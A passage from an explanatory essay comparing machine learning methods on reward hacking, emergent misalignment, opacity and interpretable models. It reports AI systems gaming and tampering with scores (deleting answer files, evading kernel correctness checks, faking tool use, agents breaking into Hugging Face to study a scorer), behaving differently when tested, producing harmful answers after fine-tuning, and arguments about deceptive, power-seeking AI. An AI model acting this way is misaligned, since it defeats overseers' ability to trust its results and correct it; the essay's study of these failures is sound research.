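Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it differs from the true reward only on behaviour that no search would find. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, and hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on the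 proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. By that standard, picking the best of 1,000 candidates with normally distributed errors isn't hacking, because the winner still beats a candidate picked at random.

A correct reward doesn't remove the problem if the system plans with an imperfect simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, for large sets of policies, the simulation will essentially always rank some policy above one that is better in reality. For finite sets of policies, the paper found no general guarantee like the one for rewards.

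### Evolution in simulators and on a chip

Researchers who use evolutionary search have met both kinds of flaw for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Small neural networks controlled the creatures' joints, but the exploit depended on the body, because a tall creature can fall without a controller. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring it.

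Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some programs then performed them only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

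Lehman and colleagues report many other cases, including these:

| Task | Score | What the search produced | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolve creatures that jump | How far the block that started lowest got from the ground | A tall pole with a heavy top, which flipped its foot into the air as it fell | Scores rose almost tenfold, so the researcher watched the creatures |
| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Energy according to a physics model | All the atoms at the same point | The physicists saw that the result was impossible |
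| Stop a landing aircraft gently | Stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot in a simulation | A force so large that the computer's number overflowed to zero | Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early |
| Infer rock layers from echoes | A standard measure of how well the waves align | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert looked at the layouts |

A search and a flawed score were enough to produce the unintended carbon arrangements and rock layers. None of these solutions was opaque, or a model that turns inputs into outputs.

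Testing candidates on physical hardware avoids simulator errors, but the score is still incomplete. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a chip with reconfigurable connections. Thompson scored each candidate by measuring how well it distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one on the chip. After thousands of generations, the search found a circuit that did this perfectly.

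However, Lehman and colleagues explain that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that chip. It performed worse when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because those parts affected the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling. The score didn't depend on whether the circuit worked on another chip or in a colder room, so the search didn't select for circuits that did. Skalse and colleagues mention another evolved circuit that was supposed to contain its own oscillator but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

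### Eurisko's readable rules

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, used neither a neural network nor training data. It worked with heuristics, or human-readable rules of thumb, some of which created new heuristics. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how each concept had a worth of up to 1,000 and a slot for the name of its creator. At first every slot contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more contained the names of heuristics.

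In Eurisko, a heuristic gained worth by helping to produce valuable ideas. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created reached almost the maximum worth, and Lenat's team couldn't see at first why. They monitored it and found that whenever another rule produced a highly rated idea, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. A LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox adds that the false credit caused Eurisko to use the heuristic more often.

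Lenat's team could read the rule and follow what it did, which Thompson could not easily do with his circuit. But reading the rule wasn't enough at first, because the exploit depended on how the rest of the program assigned credit.

### Prices and health costs

A table of numbers can learn a strategy that nobody wrote. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that, in its simplest form, keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. After each round, the algorithm moves the latest entry slightly towards

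profit + γ × (the highest entry in the row for the next situation),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later profits count for less. If two firms can each choose from 15 prices, and the situation is the pair of prices they charged last time, each table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than they would in a competitive market, without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts with a limited period of low prices, followed by a gradual return to high ones. This also happened when Calvano and colleagues gave the firms different costs or demand, changed the number of firms, or added various kinds of uncertainty.

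Whether this is a failure depends on whose aims we consider. High prices served each firm's objective of profit, but that objective left out the public's interest in competition. The experiment used a simulated market, so it can't show how often algorithms keep prices high in real ones.

In the conference slides *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Denicolò, Calvano and colleagues (2019), from the same research group, state that hand-written, rule-based pricing software, unlike these algorithms, can collude only as far as people design or instruct it to. This is an advantage of rules, but it doesn't make their combined effects predictable. Suppose one shop always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 3% more than the shop. Each round of updates multiplies the prices by 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.0197, so after 100 rounds they are about seven times as high,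 although the shops didn't collude and neither intended the increase.

An objective can also fail without any surprising strategy if people train a model to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose which patients should receive extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, which the health systems used as a measure of need. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, cost is a common choice because many datasets include it and cost data need little preparation.

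Obermeyer and his colleagues found the problem by comparing Black and white patients with the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

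Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can easily see a doctor and costs $8,000 a year, while the other can't and costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier. A better model, more data or a more readable method won't change this, because the cost predictions are already correct. Unlike the horse classifier, which used the wrong part of the photograph to predict the right answer, this model was given the wrong thing to predict. The remedy is to predict something closer to illness.

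### Readable code that passes the wrong tests

A search can exploit its tests even when it produces ordinary computer code that people can read. GenProg, another system that Lehman and colleagues describe, uses evolution to repair faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

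In another experiment, the score measured how close a program's output was to the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the files with the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none.

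Newer systems use language models to propose the changes instead of making them at random. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps a growing collection of versions. One experiment in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) aimed to stop the agent from writing as if it had used a software tool when it hadn't. The evaluation inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and penalised the model for imitating them in its ordinary text. One version scored highly without solving the problem, although another made some real progress. Such exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the checking code.

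In a larger case, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system in February 2025 that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Kernels had to give correct results, and the search favoured the fastest ones. Sakana claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory had let them avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a later statement in which Sakana acknowledged the exploit.

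Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how an exploit of this kind can work. The evaluation runs a correct program, which leaves its answer in the computer's memory. The new kernel does nothing, but the evaluation checks the same part of memory for its output and finds the correct answer there. The kernel passes, and it is extremely fast because it does no work.

In a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such flaws matter. They ran Sakana's improved system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of problems for this kind of work. The average kernel was 3.13 times as fast as the standard version, but only 1.49 times as fast after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some exploits had produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

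Many of the flaws are easy to understand once someone points them out. In some tasks, all the correct outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that outputs only zeros would pass any check that accepts errors of up to 0.01. In others, the output hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could pass by returning a fixed answer.

Lange and colleagues also had language models review kernels before testing them. The models were 73% to 82% accurate, depending on the kind of error, but they checked for ordinary mistakes, not exploits. The Stanford lab warns that after people fix the known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. An outsider was able to find Sakana's problem because the code was readable, but only after the company had published its results.

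Neural agents that act on real computers can go further than a kernel. OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### What makes exploits easier

The range of possible solutions matters more than whether they are neural networks. A linear regression can return only a list of weights, so training cannot make it delete the correct answers. GenProg's candidates could delete them because they were ordinary programs with access to files. That freedom also lets a program search make repairs that no weighted sum could express, so restricting it removes good solutions as well as exploits. Restricting the model also doesn't help when the target is wrong, since a linear model that predicted health costs accurately would overlook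 the same patients.

The methods also differ in how easily people can find an exploit by inspecting the result. Anyone who reads the code can see that GenProg's sorting program returns an empty list. A diagram of Thompson's circuit wouldn't show that disconnected parts affect it. Every number in a pricing algorithm's table is readable, but the punishment strategy is spread over many rows and is much easier to see in the sequence of prices. An alert reader would find nothing wrong in the weights of the health-risk model, but would learn a great deal from the name of the quantity it predicts.

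Systems that act have more ways to raise their scores than systems that only predict. A model trained on fixed records can improve its score only by changing its outputs, but a system that acts may also be able to change what people are measuring, or the measurement itself. Skalse and colleagues mention a common distinction, which they consider somewhat imprecise, between reward gaming and reward tampering. In gaming, a system earns undeserved reward without interfering with the measurement, while in tampering it corrupts the measurement. Sims's falling creatures are an example of gaming, and the program that deleted the answer files is an example of tampering.

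In systems such as XCON, people write the rules one by one. The rules don't compete for a score, so no search process could find flaws in the system's objective. Eurisko's rules were as readable as XCON's, but they competed for a score.

### Selected stories and missing rates

Most of these cases are anecdotes, and nobody selected them at random. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They didn't count the experiments in which nothing strange happened, so the collection shows that optimisation can find unintended solutions, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues believe that misjudged scores are probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know how often experiments go wrong.

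The selection also leaves exploits out, because people can't report the ones they don't notice. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers usually treat such results as nuisances, fix the bug and leave the story out of their papers. We therefore can't tell from the stories whether exploits are rare or common.

Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the tests. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who found hacking in five of nine settings using proxy rewards they had built by hand to study it. The result therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary objectives fail. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that developers who learned reward functions from data had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice, with some care. *EvilGenie* (2025), a collection of programming problems for language models, found much higher rates of reward hacking on ambiguous problems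 than on unambiguous ones. In some of the ambiguous problems, the tests accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so a program written without cheating could hardly pass. Only nine problems were ambiguous, but the difference suggests that a single rate for language models would mean little without a description of the tests.

None of these numbers comes from a comparison of model families. A fair comparison would give several families the same flawed score and the same number of attempts, then count the exploits. The counts would still need careful interpretation. A linear model might produce no exploits because a weighted sum can't represent them, but the same limit might leave it unable to do the task.

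## Difficulties reported so far mainly in large neural networks

Small models and evolved programs share most of the difficulties described so far. But researchers have found behaviour in large language models, the networks behind chatbots, that nobody seems to have reported in a decision tree or a kernel machine. Some philosophers also argue that neural networks are opaque in a way that other models are not.

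### What a network has learned

The philosopher Boge distinguishes two things that people may not know about a deep network: how training turned the data into the final weights, and what the network learned about the data. Someone with a record of every step of gradient descent could still be unable to say which patterns the network relies on.

Suppose a network receives the energy E and momentum p of particles and learns to tell two kinds apart. One hidden neuron might compute something close to E² − p², which in suitable units is the square of the particle's mass. A physicist who noticed this would know what the network was using. But if the neuron computed a quantity that physics had no name for yet, the physicist could follow every calculation and still not know what the quantity measured. Boge considers this second kind of opacity distinctive of deep learning.

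Another philosopher, Beisbart, roughly agrees in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that opacity stops networks from explaining the world to us. His main example is a set of networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their builders used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. If we ask why such a network predicts a warm day tomorrow, the only explanation we have is that its function turns today's measurements into a warm forecast. This explanation includes no law or cause, whereas a conventional simulation contains the equations of moving air because programmers put them there.

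Beisbart adds that a network may contain an explanation without anyone knowing. In one case, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and found that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had built Newton's second and third laws into it, which Beisbart describes as "explanation in, explanation out".

This opacity is probably not unique to networks. Beisbart writes that his conclusions extend to other kinds of machine learning, though he doesn't work out the details for each. The kernel machine that grokked modular arithmetic also learned its own features, and people could interpret those features only because they knew some number theory.

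Learned features can also be perfectly clear in a small network. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

Here h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Even if training had produced these weights, the network would not be opaque. A model becomes opaque when it has too many learned features to study, or features that match no concept people have. In this respect, large networks differ from other models in common use only in degree, though they have far more such features.

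### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular job. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

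Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful. In some, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a woman who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

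Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models, none of which developed similar behaviour. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The code alone therefore can't be responsible, and they suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

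GPT-4o also gave harmful answers after it was fine-tuned on number sequences instead of code. A model instructed to be evil had generated the nearly 15,000 sequences. The training data didn't include those instructions, but it often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The harmful answers were most frequent when a question was worded like the training examples.

Side effects of training are nothing new in themselves. In a linear model f(x) = w · x, one step of gradient descent on an example x with error e changes the weights by ηex, where η is the step size. The output for another input x′ therefore changes by

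ηe(x · x′).

If x = (1, 1, 0), x′ = (0, 1, 1), e = 2 and η = 0.1, the output for x′ rises by 0.2, because the two inputs share a feature. The output for (0, 0, 1), which shares no features with x, doesn't change. So anyone can work out beforehand which borrowers a correction will affect.

For a small step, the same formula works for a neural network if we replace x and x′ with two lists of slopes, which show how much each output would change if each weight rose slightly. These slopes depend on everything the network has learned. We can't tell by reading a programming request and a question about marriage whether their slopes overlap. A program can calculate the overlap, but the slopes change over the many steps of fine-tuning.

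Training a large model on bad code shifted its answers about marriage, boredom and politics in the same recognisable direction. Small models have no known side effects that fit together in this way. This is only weak evidence that the effect is specific to large models, because a model that only predicts loan defaults gives no answers about marriage that could get worse.

### How common the effect is

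Fine-tuning on insecure code often doesn't have this effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They then compared how the models completed 240 neutral sentences, one of which was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After fine-tuning on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after fine-tuning on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker would threaten the person with a gun.

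Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse with both random seeds after training on insecure code. Three other models were worse with only one seed. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the effect's correlation with model size was 0.67.

Smaller language models can show the effect too. Betley and colleagues cite experiments with bad medical, financial and sports advice that found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. The size at which it appears seems to depend on the training data.

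The two papers differ on whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model every ten steps. After about 40 steps, harmful answers became more likely in the models trained on insecure code than in those trained on secure code, while performance on the coding task was still improving. They concluded that early stopping was not a simple remedy. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the skill.

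Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence is better for the largest models, since they tested more of them. However, they counted a model as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, and that test could miss a small difference. Stopping early also requires checking for harm on subjects unrelated to the training, which few people would have thought to do before 2025.

The reported rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the eight questions behind the 20% figure were chosen because they produced interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear. They compared each fine-tuned model with the same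 model before fine-tuning and, for 12 of their 13 datasets, with a model trained on the same prompts with good answers.

Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed a lot in which behaviours had changed, so it wasn't possible to predict the kind of harm from the overall rate alone. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so they can't say how much of this variation would disappear with another random seed.

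### Tests and written reasoning

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that language models can recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, passing a test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Betley and colleagues found a simpler version of this problem. Some of their fine-tuned models gave harmful answers only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the question, so tests without the trigger would have missed the fault.

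Ofria's evolved programs, which stopped copying themselves during his test, show that systems without neural networks can also behave differently when tested. But those programs had evolved under the same test for many generations, and Ofria could replace the fixed inputs that distinguished the test from normal conditions. A language model was trained on text about a vast range of situations, possibly including AI tests, so it may detect signs that a scenario is artificial even when the scenario is new to it. Testers can't remove every such sign without knowing which ones affect the model's behavior.

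Many recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that this reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring.

A language model's written reasoning influences its answer but leaves out most of what happens in the hidden neurons, whereas the path through a decision tree is the whole calculation. A model might write that it is rejecting an applicant for her low income when a different address would have reversed the decision. A bank can check this by changing the address and running the model again, as it could with any model. A loan model made of 200 trees produces no written reasoning, so a network with unreliable reasoning is harder to monitor than one with reliable reasoning, but not obviously harder than the trees.

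### Arguments about learned goals

A more serious worry is that training could produce a system with aims of its own. Two well-known versions of this worry don't depend on neural networks.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce an optimiser, a model that searches through options for one that scores well by some internal objective. People designed Deep Blue to be an optimiser, but training might produce one without anyone intending it if searching is an efficient way to do the task. The model's internal objective might then not match the one its builders train it on.

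Suppose builders train a chess program purely on wins, and it learns to search for moves that capture the most pieces. If its training opponents are weak, capturing pieces wins every game, so training does not penalize this strategy. A stronger opponent can beat the program by offering pieces as bait. The training score was exactly what the builders wanted, unlike the scores exploited in evolutionary search.

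Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a model that behaves well during training to keep training from changing its objective. This scenario requires the additional assumptions that the model's objective concerns what happens after the current task, and that the model knows it is in training and expects training to end.

The argument applies to any training method that can produce a model capable of searching through options when it runs. Such a model could be an evolved program or a large neural network. A linear model computes a single weighted sum, and a decision tree follows a single path, so neither can search.

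Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised way of learning, the universal prior, that considers every possible computer program. A program L bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−L). The method discards programs that conflict with the data and predicts with a weighted average of the rest. If only two programs remain, one of 100 bits and one of 105, the shorter has 32 times the weight of the longer, and the longer has about 3% of the total. More data won't reduce that share as long as the two programs make the same predictions.

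Christiano argued that some short programs would simulate whole worlds in which intelligent beings could arise. These beings might realise that someone was using their world to make predictions. They could then make the predictions accurate until a false one would serve their purposes.

This strange argument depends on several assumptions. The simulated beings must want to influence outsiders and be able to work out who is listening. Their program, including whatever it takes to locate the right data, must be short enough to compete with programs without such beings. The learner also needs unlimited computing power, which no real learner has, and a limit on running time would probably exclude most programs that simulate a world. The argument shows that preferring simple programs that fit the data perfectly is not obviously safe, even in theory, but it provides very little evidence about any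 system that people could build.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) base their argument on how companies train deep networks today. They consider a future system that developers train broadly and then fine-tune, and whose general abilities match or exceed those of humans. They argue that it could learn to deceive people because deception earns more reward, acquire goals that extend beyond the situations in its fine-tuning, and seek power to achieve those goals.

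| Argument | What it assumes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Searching helps with the task, and training doesn't fix the internal objective | Any method whose models can run a search |
| Christiano | The learner considers all programs with unlimited computing power, and short ones contain beings who want to interfere | An idealised learner |
| Ngo and colleagues | Builders keep using today's training methods, reward sometimes favours deception, and learned goals carry over to new situations | Deep networks with general abilities |

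Ngo and colleagues' assumptions are the easiest to check because they concern existing systems and training methods. For the same reason, their argument as it stands wouldn't apply to a system built in some other way.

Emergent misalignment is weak evidence for any of these arguments. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The finding does support the narrower point that the effects of fine-tuning can spread much further than developers expect.

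### Networks and generality come together

Every current system that can write code, give medical advice and discuss a marriage is built around a large neural network trained on varied data. Researchers who find a problem in these systems therefore can't tell by observation whether it comes from the use of a neural network, the network's size, the variety of its training data or the range of tasks the system can do.

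Comparisons among networks separate some of these causes. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker recent models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. They also found it in a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so assistant training isn't necessary for the effect. If the effect becomes stronger as networks become more capable, then capability probably matters, and an equally capable system of another kind might have the same problem, though all the evidence for this comes from networks.

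A direct test would require a non-neural system of similar ability, but smaller experiments are possible. For example, someone could train a feature-learning kernel machine on addition and multiplication modulo 61, continue training it on wrong answers to additions, and check whether its multiplications go wrong in a similar way. If they did, that would suggest the effect depends less on neural networks in particular. If they didn't, the kernel machine might be too limited to show the effect.

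### Measurements inside a network

Neural networks also have features that help researchers study these problems. Software can record a network's activations, which are the values of all its hidden neurons, for any input. Unlike with a decision tree, it can also calculate gradients that show how a slight change to any activation would affect the output. Software already calculates gradients for the weights during training.

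Several groups have studied emergent misalignment by looking for a direction in a layer's activations, a list with one number for each neuron, that is associated with harmful answers. Subtracting a positive multiple of this direction from the activations makes such answers less likely. Betley and colleagues cite several papers that report such directions. Another paper reports a feature linked to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

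This helps explain the side effects. If the same internal feature contributes to many kinds of harmful answer, strengthening it by training on bad code would affect all of them. But Domingues and colleagues write that the cause is still in dispute. Some researchers emphasise a persona, others the intent implied by the data, and others the training process. Each group has supported its explanation with different models and data, so nobody can yet compare the explanations fairly.

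Knowing a model's internal features helps researchers repair it. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method that suppresses chosen features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. The method requires separate work for every model, and people have to interpret the features. Domingues and colleagues warn that some other remedies only hide the problem, leaving models that pass standard tests but misbehave when a question contains a particular trigger.

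Activations may even help predict the effects of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and could predict from them how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer could use this as an early warning, but only for questions that someone had thought to include in the test.

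## What is gained and lost by choosing another method

A builder can choose a form of model in which some faults are easy to see or can't occur at all, rather than wait to study the result after training. Each such form has its own guarantee, which is narrower than it may sound.

### Short models

A model is sparse if it uses few features or rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a search for the model f in some family that minimises

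share of training examples misclassified + λ × size(f),

where the size might be the number of rules or leaves. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error by at least one percentage point. A tree with 12 leaves and 30% error scores 0.42, so it loses to a tree with 5 leaves and 33% error, which scores 0.38.

Older programs add one condition at a time, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. CORELS, a program she helped develop, keeps searching until it has proved that no list of rules scores better. On records from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find three rules for predicting arrest within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

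The proof covers only the score on the training data. Another list may be almost as good, the pattern may fail in another county, and arrests may be the wrong thing to predict. But a short list lets people see everything the model leaves out. A judge can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh that separately. A shorter form is also less likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

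### Curves that people can edit

An additive model computes f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), with one curve per feature. Rudin gives a very simple example, a points score for predicting arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, having at least two prior arrests adds a point, and being 40 or over takes one away. Two other items can add a point each. The risks printed beside the scores follow the formula

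risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)),

so a score of 1 means a risk of 50% and a score of 2 means 73.1%. A point always has the same effect on the score but not on the risk. Going from 3 points to 4 raises the risk only from 88.1% to 95.3%.

This form makes the effect of an edit exact. If a doctor deletes the asthma curve from the pneumonia model, only the scores of asthma patients change, and each changes by the height of the deleted curve. (Any curves for pairs of features that include asthma need the same treatment.)

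However, the edit may not remove the whole fault. If nearly every asthma patient also has an inhaler prescription, and the model includes that as a feature, training could split a false discount of 0.8 into 0.4 for asthma and 0.4 for the inhaler. Deleting the asthma curve would then leave half the discount in the inhaler feature, where it could go unnoticed.

Bassan and colleagues show that, as with linear models, it can be hard to check whether a feature ever affects a yes-or-no output. A bank could see the whole income curve and still be unable to tell quickly whether income ever changes a decision.

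### Effects that only go one way

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. For example, a bank might require that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk.

To ensure that the output never falls as missed payments rise, a linear model only needs a weight that isn't negative, and an additive model only needs a curve that never falls. In boosted trees, the training program can reject any question that would break this rule. If each of 200 trees follows the rule, so does their sum. The bank therefore gets a guarantee for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the data. It doesn't have to search through combinations of leaves, as other guarantees for tree ensembles may require.

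But monotonicity fixes only the direction of an effect. A model that gives everyone the same score is monotone in every feature. Monotonicity also doesn't determine which of two applicants scores higher if one has more missed payments and the other has a lower income.

In the pneumonia model, a doctor could require that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the records, training would probably set its contribution to zero, the lowest value the rule allows. The model would no longer make the dangerous mistake of lowering a patient's predicted risk because of asthma, but it still wouldn't reflect how risky pneumonia is for asthma patients who don't get intensive care, because the records contain few of them.

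### Honest probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p.

Among borrowers with a predicted risk of 20%, a fifth should default. Predictions can meet this standard and still be badly wrong for particular people. If half of those borrowers are self-employed with a true risk of 35%, and the other half have a true risk of 5%, the average is still 20%.

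Conformal prediction, which works with any model, uses past errors to set a margin that will contain the true value at a chosen rate. For a model that predicts house prices, the margin could be the 90th smallest of its errors on 99 sales it didn't train on. The price in a new sale from the same market will then fall within that margin of the prediction at least 90% of the time, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. This rate is an average over all houses, so the margin can fail much more often for one kind of house, and the guarantee no longer holds if the market changes.

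Simple methods are not especially good at estimating probabilities. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 kinds of model on 142 tables of data. On problems with more than two classes, adding a step to correct the models' probabilities improved results about four times out of five. Only two models did worse with the correction, and both were neural networks.

Builders can apply the other constraints to neural networks too. A neural additive model uses a small network for each curve. A network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and each neuron's activation function never decreases. The constraints that provide these guarantees also limit what the network can compute.

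### Rudin's argument about accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and readability, though the common view in 2013 was that readable models usually predict less well. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records or loan applications. She writes that deep networks and forests often don't perform significantly differently from much simpler models on such data.

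Her best-known evidence is that the three rules from CORELS are about as accurate on the Broward County data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She also draws on her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that go back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the researchers could read their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Fixing these helped far more than changing the algorithm, and the most accurate models they found were sparse.

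Rudin acknowledges that readable models take effort to build. Finding the best one can be a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what counts as readable. She argues that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the analyst's time.

She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version, which companies could realistically follow, would only require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger rule to require anyone who wants to use a black box to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. That seems right, since it is nearly impossible to prove that no interpretable model would be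 as accurate.

### Objections to Rudin

Breiman, by contrast, had argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. Lipton had warned in 2016 that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care.

The COMPAS comparison is also weak evidence about whether a forest or a neural network could beat three rules, though it is good evidence that a long secret questionnaire can be unnecessary. Rudin herself notes that people designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Rearrest is also a noisy outcome, and simple models tend to do best on noisy problems.

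Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. This is a valid objection to the usual practice of fitting a simple model to imitate a complicated one. If the imitation matches the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. But the objection doesn't apply to every explanation. A sufficient reason, where a program can find one, is exactly true of one decision without reproducing the rest of the model.

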